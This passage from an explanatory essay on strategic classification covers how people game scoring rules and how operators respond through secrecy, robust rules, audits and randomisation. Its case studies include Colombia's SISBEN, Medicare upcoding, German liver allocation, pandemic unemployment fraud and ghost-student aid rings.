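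*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed thresholds are also unfair between individuals, because they inherently treat similar people differently once people respond to them. In the richer group, with a threshold of 150, a pupil with 100 books spends nothing and stays out, while one with 101 spends 1.96 and gets in.

### Rules that reward real effort

So far, we have assumed that every change people make in response to a rule is a waste of money from the operator's point of view. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that most work on strategic classification makes this assumption. But a rule can also give people a reason to improve. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when an evaluator who sees only the results of people's effort can get them to direct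 that effort where the evaluator wants.

Their main example is a class with a test and homework. A student has a fixed amount of time and can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the final grade and an hour of study adds 2. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice when the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

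The general condition for getting the student to study is that other activities can't earn the same marks in less time. Here, replacing an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, replacing it would take 20 minutes of each, saving the student 20 minutes. No grading scheme that always rewards higher marks could then get this student to study.

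Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any such scheme can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too. They apply the same reasoning to restaurants on a review site. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both its reviews and its number of visitors. A site that balances the two measures therefore gives the restaurant more reason to cook well.

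The evaluator has to know how many points an hour of each activity earns, and this can change. If a chatbot raised the points earned by copying from 3 an hour to 10, a student could replace an hour of study with 40 minutes of cheating and 12 minutes of copying, and the teacher would no longer have a weighting that works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to features that affect one another and to people who know only part of the rule, and finds that good rules can be hard to compute.

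Rewarding effort also suits systems that select on merit better than those that select on need. A lender is glad if applicants become more reliable, but a housing agency doesn't want homeless people to become more vulnerable in order to raise their scores.

### Which assumptions hold

The basic model assumes that people know the rule, respond to it rationally, have costs that the operator knows, and act independently. Ordinary applicants often don't know the rule or don't respond to it rationally. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond optimally and expect them to learn over time, as self-published romance authors did when they used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that an operator raise its threshold gradually as people learn.

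Raising the threshold too early hurts people who don't game. If no family buys books, a threshold of 150 rejects every qualified pupil with 101 to 149 books, which is 49 out of 100 under the even spread assumed above. A rule that assumes people will game it is hardest on those who don't know how or refuse to. Anti-fraud checks can harm honest applicants in a similar way.

The operator may be just as unsure of people's costs. A school can't know how many times each applicant could afford to retake a test. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) study an operator who has to learn a rule without knowing each person's ability to manipulate, which varies. Without gaming, an operator choosing among 1,000 candidate rules, one of them perfect, can find a reliable one after about ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half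 of the remaining candidates. Shao and colleagues find that the operator can learn about as efficiently with gaming if it sees people's original features before choosing a rule and each person can move any distance up to a personal limit. If people's options follow no such pattern, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, which is little better than trying them one by one.

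*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic. It shows that gaming doesn't stop an operator from learning anything it could otherwise learn, provided that each person has only a limited number of possible manipulations. The operator needn't know exactly which manipulations are possible if it can narrow them down to a known family. It makes far fewer mistakes, however, if it sees people's original features before it commits to a rule, so records that predate the rule are worth keeping.

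The cost of gaming a rule may also depend on the rule itself. A university that gives weight to extracurricular activities may also make test scores slightly easier to manipulate. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a classifier that anticipates such effects is more accurate than one that ignores them. An operator can also try to measure these costs directly, as researchers did in a field experiment in Kenya.

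*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models people who copy one another instead of responding to a scoring rule independently. Rejected people look for similar people whom the system accepted and change their own features to resemble them. This works especially well against a system designed to make similar decisions for similar people. Lv and colleagues simulated such imitation on six real datasets, on topics such as credit default and spam, and one synthetic dataset of mobile payments. Classifiers trained to expect independent responses typically lost 2–4% of their accuracy, and about 1–2% when people were equally likely to imitate or to respond independently. On the synthetic data, a classifier trained to expect imitation was 86% accurate, against 76% for the standard one. Imitation also makes knowledge of the rule less important, since applicants who can see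 who was accepted can copy them.

An organised fraud ring probably knows the rule better than an ordinary applicant, because it can submit many applications and see which succeed, and it has a strong motive to respond rationally. Its members can also share what they buy, which breaks the assumption that people act independently at costs the operator knows. Suppose the school inspects one home at a time. Four families with no books can buy 150 between them for 6, or 1.50 each, and carry them from house to house before each inspection. All four children get in. If the school raises the threshold to 300, the ring needs seven families, but an honest pupil with 200 books would have to spend 4 and stays out. Raising the threshold worked against individuals, but against a ring it mostly excludes honest pupils.

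Ghost students violate a more basic assumption, that every application comes from a real person with features of their own. The criminals decide how many applicants there are, and an application that uses a stolen identity has no honest version for the operator to judge correctly.

Sharing methods doesn't make every part of gaming a system easier. Spammers can swap advice about wording, but each message still needs its link. A fraud ring can copy an essay hundreds of times, but it still has to collect the money. Features that a ring needs to collect its gain, such as the account that receives the payment, should therefore be harder to game than features its members can prepare once and reuse.

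## Secrecy, manipulation-resistant rules and audits

The simplest defence against gaming is to hide the rule. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit, and keeps both the formula and each taxpayer's score secret. The argument is that if people knew which returns attract an audit, those whose returns don't could cheat without fear. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) shows how common this reasoning is. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement guidelines that could help people get round the law. Credit bureaus argue that borrowers who knew the scoring formula would hide risky behaviour. When the consumer group Consumers Union tried to obtain the scoring models of four large insurers, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public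 interest.

### When disclosure leads to gaming

Cofone and Strandburg reply that people can game a published rule in far fewer cases than operators claim. Disclosure does harm only when three conditions hold together:

- The feature has only a loose connection to the quality that the operator cares about.
- The people being judged can easily change the feature.
- Their changes lead to wrong decisions.

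The last condition matters because some people respond to a rule by becoming more deserving, and others respond by correcting a mistake the algorithm would otherwise have made about them, such as the amputee veteran's low housing score.

The main example is an algorithm that helps a parole board. The board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but the algorithm predicts rearrest. It uses features such as past arrests, employment, gang membership and behaviour in prison, taken from records that may contain errors. A prisoner who learns all this still can't undo an arrest or edit the records. They can only behave better in prison, which the board presumably wants anyway.

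Disclosure can also be partial. The board could announce that its tool predicts rearrest, not violence. Critics could then object to using rearrest as a proxy for violence, but prisoners wouldn't learn what to fake to improve their scores.

A rule is usually hard to game when the feature it uses is closely tied to the quality it is meant to detect, but Cofone and Strandburg note an exception. A gang's meeting place may be an excellent sign of drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching it and meets somewhere else.

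Cofone and Strandburg's case is strongest for records that somebody else keeps. It is weaker for self-reports, such as answers to a housing survey, and for anything written, since chatbots have made convincing text much easier to produce since 2019. The three conditions are still a good test, but more features probably meet them now. Operators can also invest in a rule that is harder to game, an option that arguments for secrecy tend to omit. Cofone and Strandburg warn that an operator's private interests may lead it to prefer secrecy even where a better rule would serve the public more.

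### Does hiding the rule work?

Hiding a rule can confuse people. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes a field experiment in Kenya that paid people for using their phones as, for example, a high earner would. When participants could see the scoring rule, about 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded. When they couldn't, only 38.5% did, so people who were guessing moved in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

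Uncertainty about a hidden rule can also discourage people from trying to game it. Faking takes effort or money whether or not it works, so people who dislike risk are less likely to try when they can't be sure of the reward. The uncertainty makes no difference to people who care only about their average gain and whose guesses about the rule are right on average.

A patient adversary can infer a secret rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a phone-based lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. The fraudster worked out the lender's formula, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Secrecy had protected the formula from ordinary borrowers, but the lender had no warning of when that protection would fail.

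Hiding a rule can even increase an operator's errors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who know only past rules, as when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. These applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. Hiding the current rule instead of publishing it can multiply the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of starting points from which people could reach the same set of features.

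When a rule is published, applicants who can't get accepted whatever they do have no reason to change their features, so the operator sees their real ones. Applicants guessing at a secret rule may change their features for nothing, and the operator can't tell what the original features were. Applicants with long memories also keep responding to rules that the operator has dropped.

These are worst-case results for an operator that is still learning its rule, and they assume that applicants know the old rules exactly. They prove that secrecy can backfire but don't show how often it does. Secrecy probably works best when outsiders can learn little from past decisions and the operator already has a good rule.

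### Fitting the rule to gamed behaviour

Operators often combine secrecy with retraining, which means refitting the rule after people have started to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features. The most predictive feature was also the easiest to fake. An ordinary regression gave it a weight of 3.01 and had a squared error of 0.25 on data without gaming. Once the simulated people responded to the rule, the error rose to 4,198. Retraining on their gamed behaviour cut the weight to almost zero, but people then gamed the other features, and the error was still 1,491. The next retraining returned the weight to 3.01. Retraining failed here because each new rule was fitted to behaviour that changed once the rule was in use. The researchers chose these settings to make manipulation damaging, and in other cases retraining does settle down.

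Their alternative is to predict the gaming before choosing the rule. Suppose the operator's score is α + β′*x*, where *x* is the list of a person's features and β the list of their weights. A person whose natural features are *x*₀ can change them to *x* at a cost of ½(*x* − *x*₀)′*C*(*x* − *x*₀). The diagonal entries of the matrix *C* measure how hard each feature is to change by itself, and the other entries allow for changes that make one another easier or harder. The person gains most from

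*x*\* = *x*₀ + *C*⁻¹β.

Behaviour therefore shifts by the inverse of the cost matrix times the weights. With a single feature, the shift is β/*c*, the amount of faking in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

If *y* is the score that the operator would ideally give, an ordinary regression picks the α and β that minimise the average of (*y* − α − β′*x*₀)². The robust method minimises the average of

(*y* − α − β′(*x*₀ + *C*⁻¹β))².

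The weights now appear twice, because they determine both how the operator scores a feature and how far people move it.

If everybody had the same costs, gaming would do little damage. With the weight of 2 and cost of 4 from the earlier example, the operator could subtract the one undeserved point from every score. But if half the population had a cost of 40, that half would gain only 0.1 points, and the operator couldn't subtract the right amount from each person without knowing who finds faking easy. The robust method deals with this mainly by reducing the weights on features where these differences are large.

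LASSO, a standard method for keeping a rule simple, doesn't address the problem. It adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, so weak predictors drop out of the rule. Because it selects predictors using unmanipulated data, it can drop a feature that is hard to fake and keep one that is easy to fake. In another of the simulations, one feature was somewhat more predictive than the other but eight times easier to change. As the penalty rose, LASSO first dropped the feature that was harder to change.

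### The Kenya experiment

An operator must know the costs in *C* to use the robust method. Björkegren and colleagues measured them with a smartphone app that 1,557 people in Nairobi installed. The app imitated digital lenders' apps, which turn data on phone use into a credit score, and recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's behaviour, such as calls, texts and battery level.

Each week the app offered its users a "challenge". In some weeks it paid them a flat amount whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. In others, it paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Randomising the rates let the researchers attribute differences in behaviour to the payments and calculate how hard each behaviour was to change.

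By their estimates, a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week, while one cent per call would produce only about two extra outgoing calls. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed they had a characteristic such as a high income or a high score on an intelligence test. The researchers randomised whether people faced a LASSO rule or a robust one, and whether they saw the formula. For income, the LASSO rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the penalty on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters, and replaced incoming texts with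 evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

The table gives the typical payment error across all the characteristics, measured as the root mean squared difference between what the rule paid and what it should have paid.

| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

In the October 2025 version of their study, Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosing the standard LASSO rule cut its performance by 23%, while switching from the hidden LASSO rule to a disclosed robust rule cut performance by 9.3%. Disclosure raised the robust rule's error by about 11% compared with its own hidden version, roughly half the increase for LASSO.

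Among the disclosed rules, the robust one had significantly lower error across all characteristics combined, but the difference for income alone could easily be due to chance. According to the online appendix, the researchers chose characteristics for which the two methods gave clearly different rules. These tend to be the most sensitive to manipulation, so the average benefit for other characteristics may be smaller. The app was also a weak predictor, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. Even so, this is much better evidence than Hardt and colleagues' simulation of spammers, because real people had money at stake and chose their own responses.

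Few operators can run such an experiment before launch. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to different rewards, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule fitted to these guesses did much better than LASSO on one characteristic and very slightly worse on another.

An adversary's obvious next move is to find an easier way to fake behavior than the operator measured. The participants in Nairobi mostly used their phones by hand, but a fraudster could write a script that sends texts between many phones all night. The operator would then need new measurements, and relying on the old ones in the meantime would give it false confidence.

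### Audits that make lying unprofitable

A false answer on an application form takes no more effort than a true one, so the main deterrent is the risk that somebody checks. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik study an agency that can audit a limited number of reports. An applicant caught lying loses the good and pays a fine.

Let the good be worth 1, the fine *c* and the chance of an audit *p*. A liar gets the good with probability 1 − *p* and pays the fine with probability *p*, so the expected gain from lying is

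(1 − *p*) − *pc* = 1 − (1 + *c*)*p*.

Lying stops being profitable when (1 + *c*)*p* reaches 1, which is the point where the chance of an audit times the whole penalty, including the lost good, equals the gain. For a benefit worth £1,000 and a fine of £3,000, the agency has to audit one report in four. A liar then has a 75% chance of gaining £1,000 and a 25% chance of losing £3,000, for an average gain of zero. With a fine of £1,000, the agency would have to audit half of all reports.

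If everyone who passes a fixed threshold gets the good, the agency's best policy is to never audit reports that must be true, always audit those that must be false, and audit all others with equal probability. Any lie that gets a person over the threshold is worth the same, so if the agency audited some kinds of claim less often, liars would make those claims.

The benefits office from the earlier example doesn't follow this policy. It reviews only the claims that its model flags, so anyone who learns to avoid a flag can lie without risk. Suppose instead that its records already settled 7,200 of the 10,000 weekly claims and it reviewed the rest at random. Its 700 reviews would then cover a quarter of the remaining 2,800 claims, and the £3,000 fine would make lying unprofitable. Without those records, 700 reviews would cover only 7% of claims, and the fine would have to exceed £13,000. The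 office could publish the random policy in full, because knowing it doesn't help anyone avoid an audit.

Auditing is harder when goods are scarce. If an agency gives *k* places to the *k* highest scorers, the value of a lie depends on what everyone else reports. When an audit removes a liar, the place goes to the next person in line. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best audit policy in this setting is NP-hard, even with four applicants.

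Auditing the winners at random is a reasonable substitute. If the agency can audit *B* of the *k* winners, and the fine for lying is *c* times the value of a place, the incentive to lie exceeds the incentive under the best policy by at most 1 − (1 + *c*)*B*/*k*, or by zero if that number is negative. With 100 places and a fine equal to the value of a place, 50 audits remove the incentive. With 40 audits, lying could still be worth up to a fifth of a place.

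Fines are a poor deterrent for people who can't pay them. A housing agency can hardly collect the value of a home from a homeless applicant, and under the formula, an agency that can't impose a fine must audit every winner. Large fines also fall on honest people when an auditor wrongly finds that they lied, an error the model excludes.

A ring that uses stolen identities also escapes the fine. Each audit stops only one of its hundreds of applications, and if the agency audits a quarter of them, the other three quarters still bring in money. Random audits work against such a ring only by revealing connections between applications, such as a shared bank account.

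### Choosing whom to audit

An agency that deals with a few large organisations, rather than thousands of individuals, may be able to work out which of them game the most. In the US, private insurers report their members' diagnoses to Medicare, the public health programme for older people. Medicare pays more for sicker members, which rewards insurers for adding diagnoses. Looking for unusual reports won't identify the insurers that do this if most of them exaggerate a little. Ranking insurers by the number of diagnoses would punish those with the sickest members.

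*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every insurer weighs the extra payment from exaggerating against the downsides, but that these downsides deter some insurers more than others. It shows that an insurer's reports can't reveal the strength of this deterrence, λ, because nobody knows the true rate of illness among its members.

In their example, an insurer reports its members' true rate of illness plus 1/(2λ). An insurer with a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5% reports 10%, while one with a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12% reports about 13.7%. The first insurer exaggerates three times as much but still reports less illness.

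The solution is to compare the two on the same patients. The first insurer would have reported 17% for the second one's members, against the 13.7% that the second did report. Nobody observes that 17%, but an agency can estimate it in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict a reported diagnosis from a patient's characteristics and the identity of the insurer.
2. Switch the insurer's identity while keeping the patients the same, and record how the predicted rate changes.
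3. Repeat this for every pair of insurers, and use the differences to rank them.

This is a standard form of causal inference, with the insurer analyzed as if it were a medical treatment. It ranks the insurers by how much they exaggerate but does not estimate the amount for each one.

On synthetic data, where the researchers knew who was gaming, the method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than the alternatives. On real Medicare claims, the rankings correlated with the share of for-profit healthcare providers, which other researchers suspect of encouraging gaming. This correlation is suggestive but doesn't confirm that any particular insurer cheated. The method assumes that the recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference between patients and that gaming explains any remaining difference in reports. An insurer whose doctors look harder for illness would also rank high,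 so a high rank justifies an audit but not a penalty.

Insurers that know about the ranking could also alter the patient characteristics to make their members look sicker to the comparison model. Or they could exaggerate at the same rate as their competitors, since a ranking can't detect exaggeration that is equal across insurers. If an agency audited only the insurers at the top of the list, those at the bottom could cheat without being audited, so the agency should keep some audits random.

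### Rules that leave nothing to gain from faking

An operator can use audits to punish false reports after the fact, and can also choose a rule that makes faking not worth the trouble. A sharp threshold makes gaming attractive because buying one more book can move a pupil from certain rejection to certain admission. If each book raised the pupil's chance of admission only slightly, the improvement might not be worth the price.

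Perez-Richet and Skreta (2025), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, turn this idea into a condition. Let *q*(*s*) be the chance that somebody with score *s* receives the good, and let *c*(*t*|*s*) be the lowest cost at which anyone with that score could fake a score of *t*, as a share of what the good is worth to them. Nobody gains by faking if, for every pair of scores,

*q*(*t*) − *q*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*t*|*s*).

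In the earlier example, a book cost 0.04 and admission was worth 2, so each book cost 2% of the value of admission. The chance of admission can therefore rise by at most two percentage points per book. One such rule raises the chance from zero at 75 books to certainty at 125. The table compares this rule with the threshold of 150 books, which admitted exactly the qualified pupils, those with more than 100 books, but made many of them buy more.

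| Books at home | Family's gain with a threshold of 150 | Chance under the gradual rule | Family's average gain under the gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 52% | 1.04 |
| 125 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 |

No family is worse off on average, and nobody buys books just to look qualified, but the school's decisions are less accurate. With one pupil at each number of books, the school would admit 6.5 unqualified pupils on average and turn away six qualified ones. The families of qualified pupils would save 49 units of spending, which equals the value to them of 24 or 25 school places.

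Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that this pattern is general. When supply is unlimited and there are no quotas, applicants at every score prefer the best falsification-proof rule to the operator's best rule. If large fakes cost less per unit than small ones, the falsification-proof rule can leave the operator only slightly worse off and applicants much better off. Preventing manipulation may also have wider benefits. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a scandal over manipulated liver allocation in Germany, after which organ donation fell by 20% to 40%.

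The rule's weakness is that whoever can fake most cheaply limits how much each book can raise anyone's chance of admission. If a few families could get books at a tenth of the price, each book could raise the chance by only 0.2 percentage points. Going from no chance to certainty would take 500 books, and the school would be running something close to a lottery. The presence of people who can fake cheaply can help honest applicants with low scores and hurt honest applicants with high ones.

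Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, reach a similar rule in a different way. They look for the randomised rule that maximises accuracy minus what qualified people spend on faking. When people are judged on a single feature and their costs of faking it are reasonably simple, the best rule is again one under which nobody fakes.

They also explain why such rules are rare. The law may require an operator to treat identical applicants identically. And once everyone is honest, the operator can see exactly who qualifies, so it could make more accurate decisions by replacing the lottery with a sharp cut-off. Applicants who expect this will start faking again, so the rule works only if the operator can commit to keeping it. A single college among many has even less reason to keep that commitment, since most of the benefit of honest applications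 goes to other colleges.

Their solution is to give the operator less precise information. Suppose an inspector estimates the number of books by eye, with errors spread evenly up to 25 either way, and the school admits anyone with an estimate of at least 100. A pupil with 80 books then has a 10% chance of admission and one with 101 has a 52% chance, as in the table. If pupils at every number of books are equally common, the school no longer has a reason to depart from the rule, because a cut-off of 100 is the most accurate use of its estimates. Braverman and Garg also construct cases in which noise makes a rule more accurate overall and equally accurate for groups with different costs.

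Chance protects a system only if each person gets one draw. A ring that submits 50 applications under stolen names, each with a 10% chance, should win about five places without improving any application. An honest family could also get another draw by asking for a second inspection, as some assessors did with the housing survey. An operator that uses chance or noise therefore has to ensure that getting a second draw is at least as hard as faking the score.

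## Undeserved gains from public programmes

In 1997 Colombia's government gave municipal officials the formula that decided which families counted as poor. From the following year, an unusual number of families scored just low enough to qualify for benefits.

### Colombia's poverty score

The system, known by its Spanish initials, SISBEN, used a fixed rule and no AI. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, asking about utilities, housing, education, earnings and the make-up of the household. Central government software turned the answers into a weighted score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 many other programmes used the score too. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people, roughly 40% of the population, whom municipalities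 interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

The evidence of manipulation comes from bunching, a pile-up of scores on the favourable side of a cut-off. Small differences in circumstance decide whether a family scores 46 or 48, so without manipulation the number of families should change smoothly from one score to the next. Suppose a town has 1,000 families at every score near the cut-off of 47, and somebody moves 200 families from each of the scores 48, 49 and 50 down to 45, 46 and 47. There are now 1,200 families at each of the three lower scores and 800 at each of the three higher ones. A drop of a third exactly at the cut-off for insurance is hard to explain innocently. The excess of 600 families also gives an estimate of how many were moved. It can't show which of the 3,600 families at the lower scores they were, so it doesn't justify refusing insurance to any particular family.

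For the years before 1998, Camacho and Conover could not distinguish the drop at 47 from zero. The drop then appeared and grew each year. Sometime after July 1997, the planning department had presented the formula to municipal administrators and handed it out as a pamphlet.

The researchers also checked whether the drop had an innocent cause. Scores were spread smoothly around 47 in household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, so neither the formula nor the state of the economy produced the drop. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods also barely changed, which suggests that officials had not simply become better at finding poor people.

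Manipulation was easy for anyone with access to the data. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, which means that people had mostly falsified the answers and let the program calculate the scores. Once somebody knew a set of answers that gave a passing score, they could enter it repeatedly. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. They also had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, so it is very unlikely that the answers matched because neighbours copied from each other.

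Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people nationwide with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% fell below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. Most of them (91%) were interviewed after 1997. If half of the 415,000 would have qualified anyway, roughly 195,000 qualified through false answers. This count misses anyone who varied the answers, and it probably includes some families who really were alike.

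Why would an official do this for strangers? The answer seems to be votes. In the researchers' model, a politician lowers the scores of a share *p* of the people above the cut-off, where

*p* = *kRb*(1 − *F*)/*c*.

*R* is the value of winning office, *b* the benefit to a voter, 1 − *F* the share of people above the cut-off, *c* the cost of cheating, and *k* a term for how easily voters switch sides. Releasing the eligibility formula to officials reduced *c*. Before that, politicians could win votes more easily by holding many interviews just before an election than by cheating, because people believed an interview was enough to qualify. Interviews did rise before the 1997 mayoral elections, and the pre-election spikes disappeared after 1998.

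The drop at 47 was larger in places with close mayoral races, as the model predicts. When the previous margin of victory was about 18 percentage points narrower, the drop was about 0.18 standard deviations larger, a modest effect. The drop tended to be smaller where more people read newspapers and there were more community organisations, though this evidence is weaker. Mayors could not run for a second consecutive term, but they could still help their party or prepare for another post.

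Poor families lost most, because they had to share the budget with people who should not have qualified. The country also lost a way to find out whether its programmes worked. Researchers often compare families just below a cut-off with families just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. That comparison is invalid if some families are below the cut-off because they know local officials.

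A later version of Colombia's system predicts a household's capacity to generate income and checks the household's answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation. These checks should make an invented household easier to detect, but they offer less protection against an official who can also alter the databases.

### Payment by diagnosis

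In Colombia, people falsified the data for somebody else's benefit, but in Medicare Advantage, the part of US Medicare that private insurers run, the organisation that reports the data also receives the money.

The government pays an insurer a monthly amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score. The score comes from a regression that assigns weights to age, sex and the diagnoses that doctors recorded in the previous year. If the base payment is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis has a weight of 0.3, recording it brings the insurer another $3,600 a year, whether or not anyone treats the condition. Adjusting for risk has a sensible purpose, because insurers would try to avoid sick people if the payment were flat.

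The weights come from traditional Medicare, which mostly pays doctors for each service and so gives them little reason to record every condition. An insurer that records all of its members' illnesses will therefore seem to have sicker members than it does, even if every diagnosis is true. The term "upcoding" covers both this complete recording and the fraudulent use of diagnoses that no doctor would defend.

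Finding more diagnoses costs insurers little compared with the extra payments they receive for them. Insurers send nurses to members' homes and hire firms to search old medical charts. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2024 that diagnoses found only through home assessments and related chart reviews brought insurers $7.5 billion for 2023. No other record of care that year mentioned those conditions, so either the patients went without treatment or they weren't ill. AI coding tools read charts and suggest billable diagnoses, which removes most of the labour of searching. These tools can also find real illnesses that a doctor forgot to record, so using them is not in itself evidence of cheating.

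The economists Geruso and Layton found in *Upcoding* (2020) that private plans produced risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated the resulting overpayment at about $40 billion for 2025. Taxpayers pay most of this, and people in traditional Medicare pay part of it through higher premiums.

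The government reduces all insurers' scores by a fixed percentage to compensate. This penalises an insurer that codes modestly and leaves an aggressive one ahead, which is why Chang and colleagues tried to rank insurers individually. A revised formula, which the government phased in between 2024 and 2026, drops some of the diagnoses that insurers could most easily add, which should reduce the overpayment. In May 2025 the government also announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year, using software to flag unsupported diagnoses and about 2,000 human coders, up from 40.

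### Transplant waiting lists

Doctors who exaggerate a patient's illness to get them an organ usually do so for someone who would die without one, and a patient they have never met dies instead.

Germany ranks liver patients by the MELD score, a statistical formula that predicts death within three months from three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

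INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine measures how badly the kidneys work. Because dialysis cleans the blood and would hide kidney failure, the rules set creatinine to 4 for a patient who has had dialysis twice in the past week. For a patient with a normal creatinine of 1, a false report of dialysis therefore adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points, on a scale from 6 to 40. Reporting dialysis took only an entry on a form, whereas faking the blood tests would have required tampering with samples.

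In 2012 it emerged that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen had made such false reports. The scores had not revealed the deception; an anonymous caller had alerted the foundation that coordinates organ donation. Inspectors then reviewed Germany's liver transplant programmes and found serious breaches at four hospitals. In 2015 a court acquitted the surgeon at the centre of the Göttingen case, partly because false reporting had not been a crime at the time. Doctors who lied had faced almost no penalty beyond the risk to their careers.

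Some patients lost their place in the queue, but the scandal may have done more harm by reducing donations for everyone on the list. Germany had 1,200 deceased donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013, a fall of 27%, which is within the range that Perez-Richet and Skreta cite. At about three organs per donor, that is nearly a thousand fewer organs a year. The scandal can't account for the whole fall, because donations had begun to drop before the news broke, and later research found that hospitals were failing to report potential donors. Still, the timing fits a loss of trust, and queue-jumping alone could not plausibly have deprived other patients of a thousand organs a year.

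The United States had an easier rule to game. Until early 2002, a liver patient's priority depended partly on being in intensive care, which the patient's own doctors decided. In 2003, the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle allegations by one of its own transplant surgeons that it had put patients in intensive care to move them up the list. Intensive care stopped counting when the country switched to MELD. Jason Snyder found in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) that its use before transplants then fell sharply, most of all where several hospitals competed for the same organs. Patients' health presumably had not improved that suddenly, which suggests that some of the earlier stays were meant to raise patients' priority.

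### Pandemic unemployment benefits

The largest losses came from a programme with hardly any measurement. In 2020 the United States extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people and others whom the normal system left out. Eligibility depended on a fixed rule, and at first claimants only had to certify that they met it, because the government wanted to pay them quickly and had no wage records for many of them.

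A stolen name and Social Security number were therefore almost enough to collect benefits. The Labor Department's inspector general found one number used on claims in 40 states, 29 of which paid a total of more than $222,000. Each claim might have looked ordinary to the state that received it, and only someone who compared the states' records could see the repetition.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The figure is an extrapolation, because courts have dealt with only a small part of the fraud. Taxpayers lost the money, and some honest claimants waited weeks while states froze accounts to look for fraud.

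### Ghost students

A ring that steals student aid also needs other people's identities, but its fake students have to go undetected for months. US student aid follows a fixed formula based mainly on family finances. The rings cheated on two other requirements: that the applicant is the person named on the form, and that this person is really studying.

Such schemes predate chatbots. The IRS's *Five individuals sentenced in $12 million federal financial aid fraud scheme* describes organisers who recruited people to pose as students and did their homework and exams for them. A man in Detroit pleaded guilty over a $16 million scheme that, according to the Justice Department, lasted a decade and involved more than 1,000 fake students. That averages at most $16,000 per fake student, and the scheme required years of work on forms and coursework.

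Colleges' move to online classes during the pandemic "really did open the door" to this fraud, an official in the Education Department's inspector general's office told Good Morning America. AI then made it easier by automating much of the work. According to a press-conference account in Slashdot's *Thousands of 'Ghost Students' Use AI to Steal Millions In Student Loans* (2026), some fraudsters even simulate a student's presence in an online classroom. They aim to keep the student enrolled because each semester brings another payment.

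The aid first pays the college's fees, and the student receives what is left. Colleges with low fees and open admissions are the best targets. A $4,000 award leaves $3,000 to steal at a college that charges $1,000, but may leave nothing at an expensive university.

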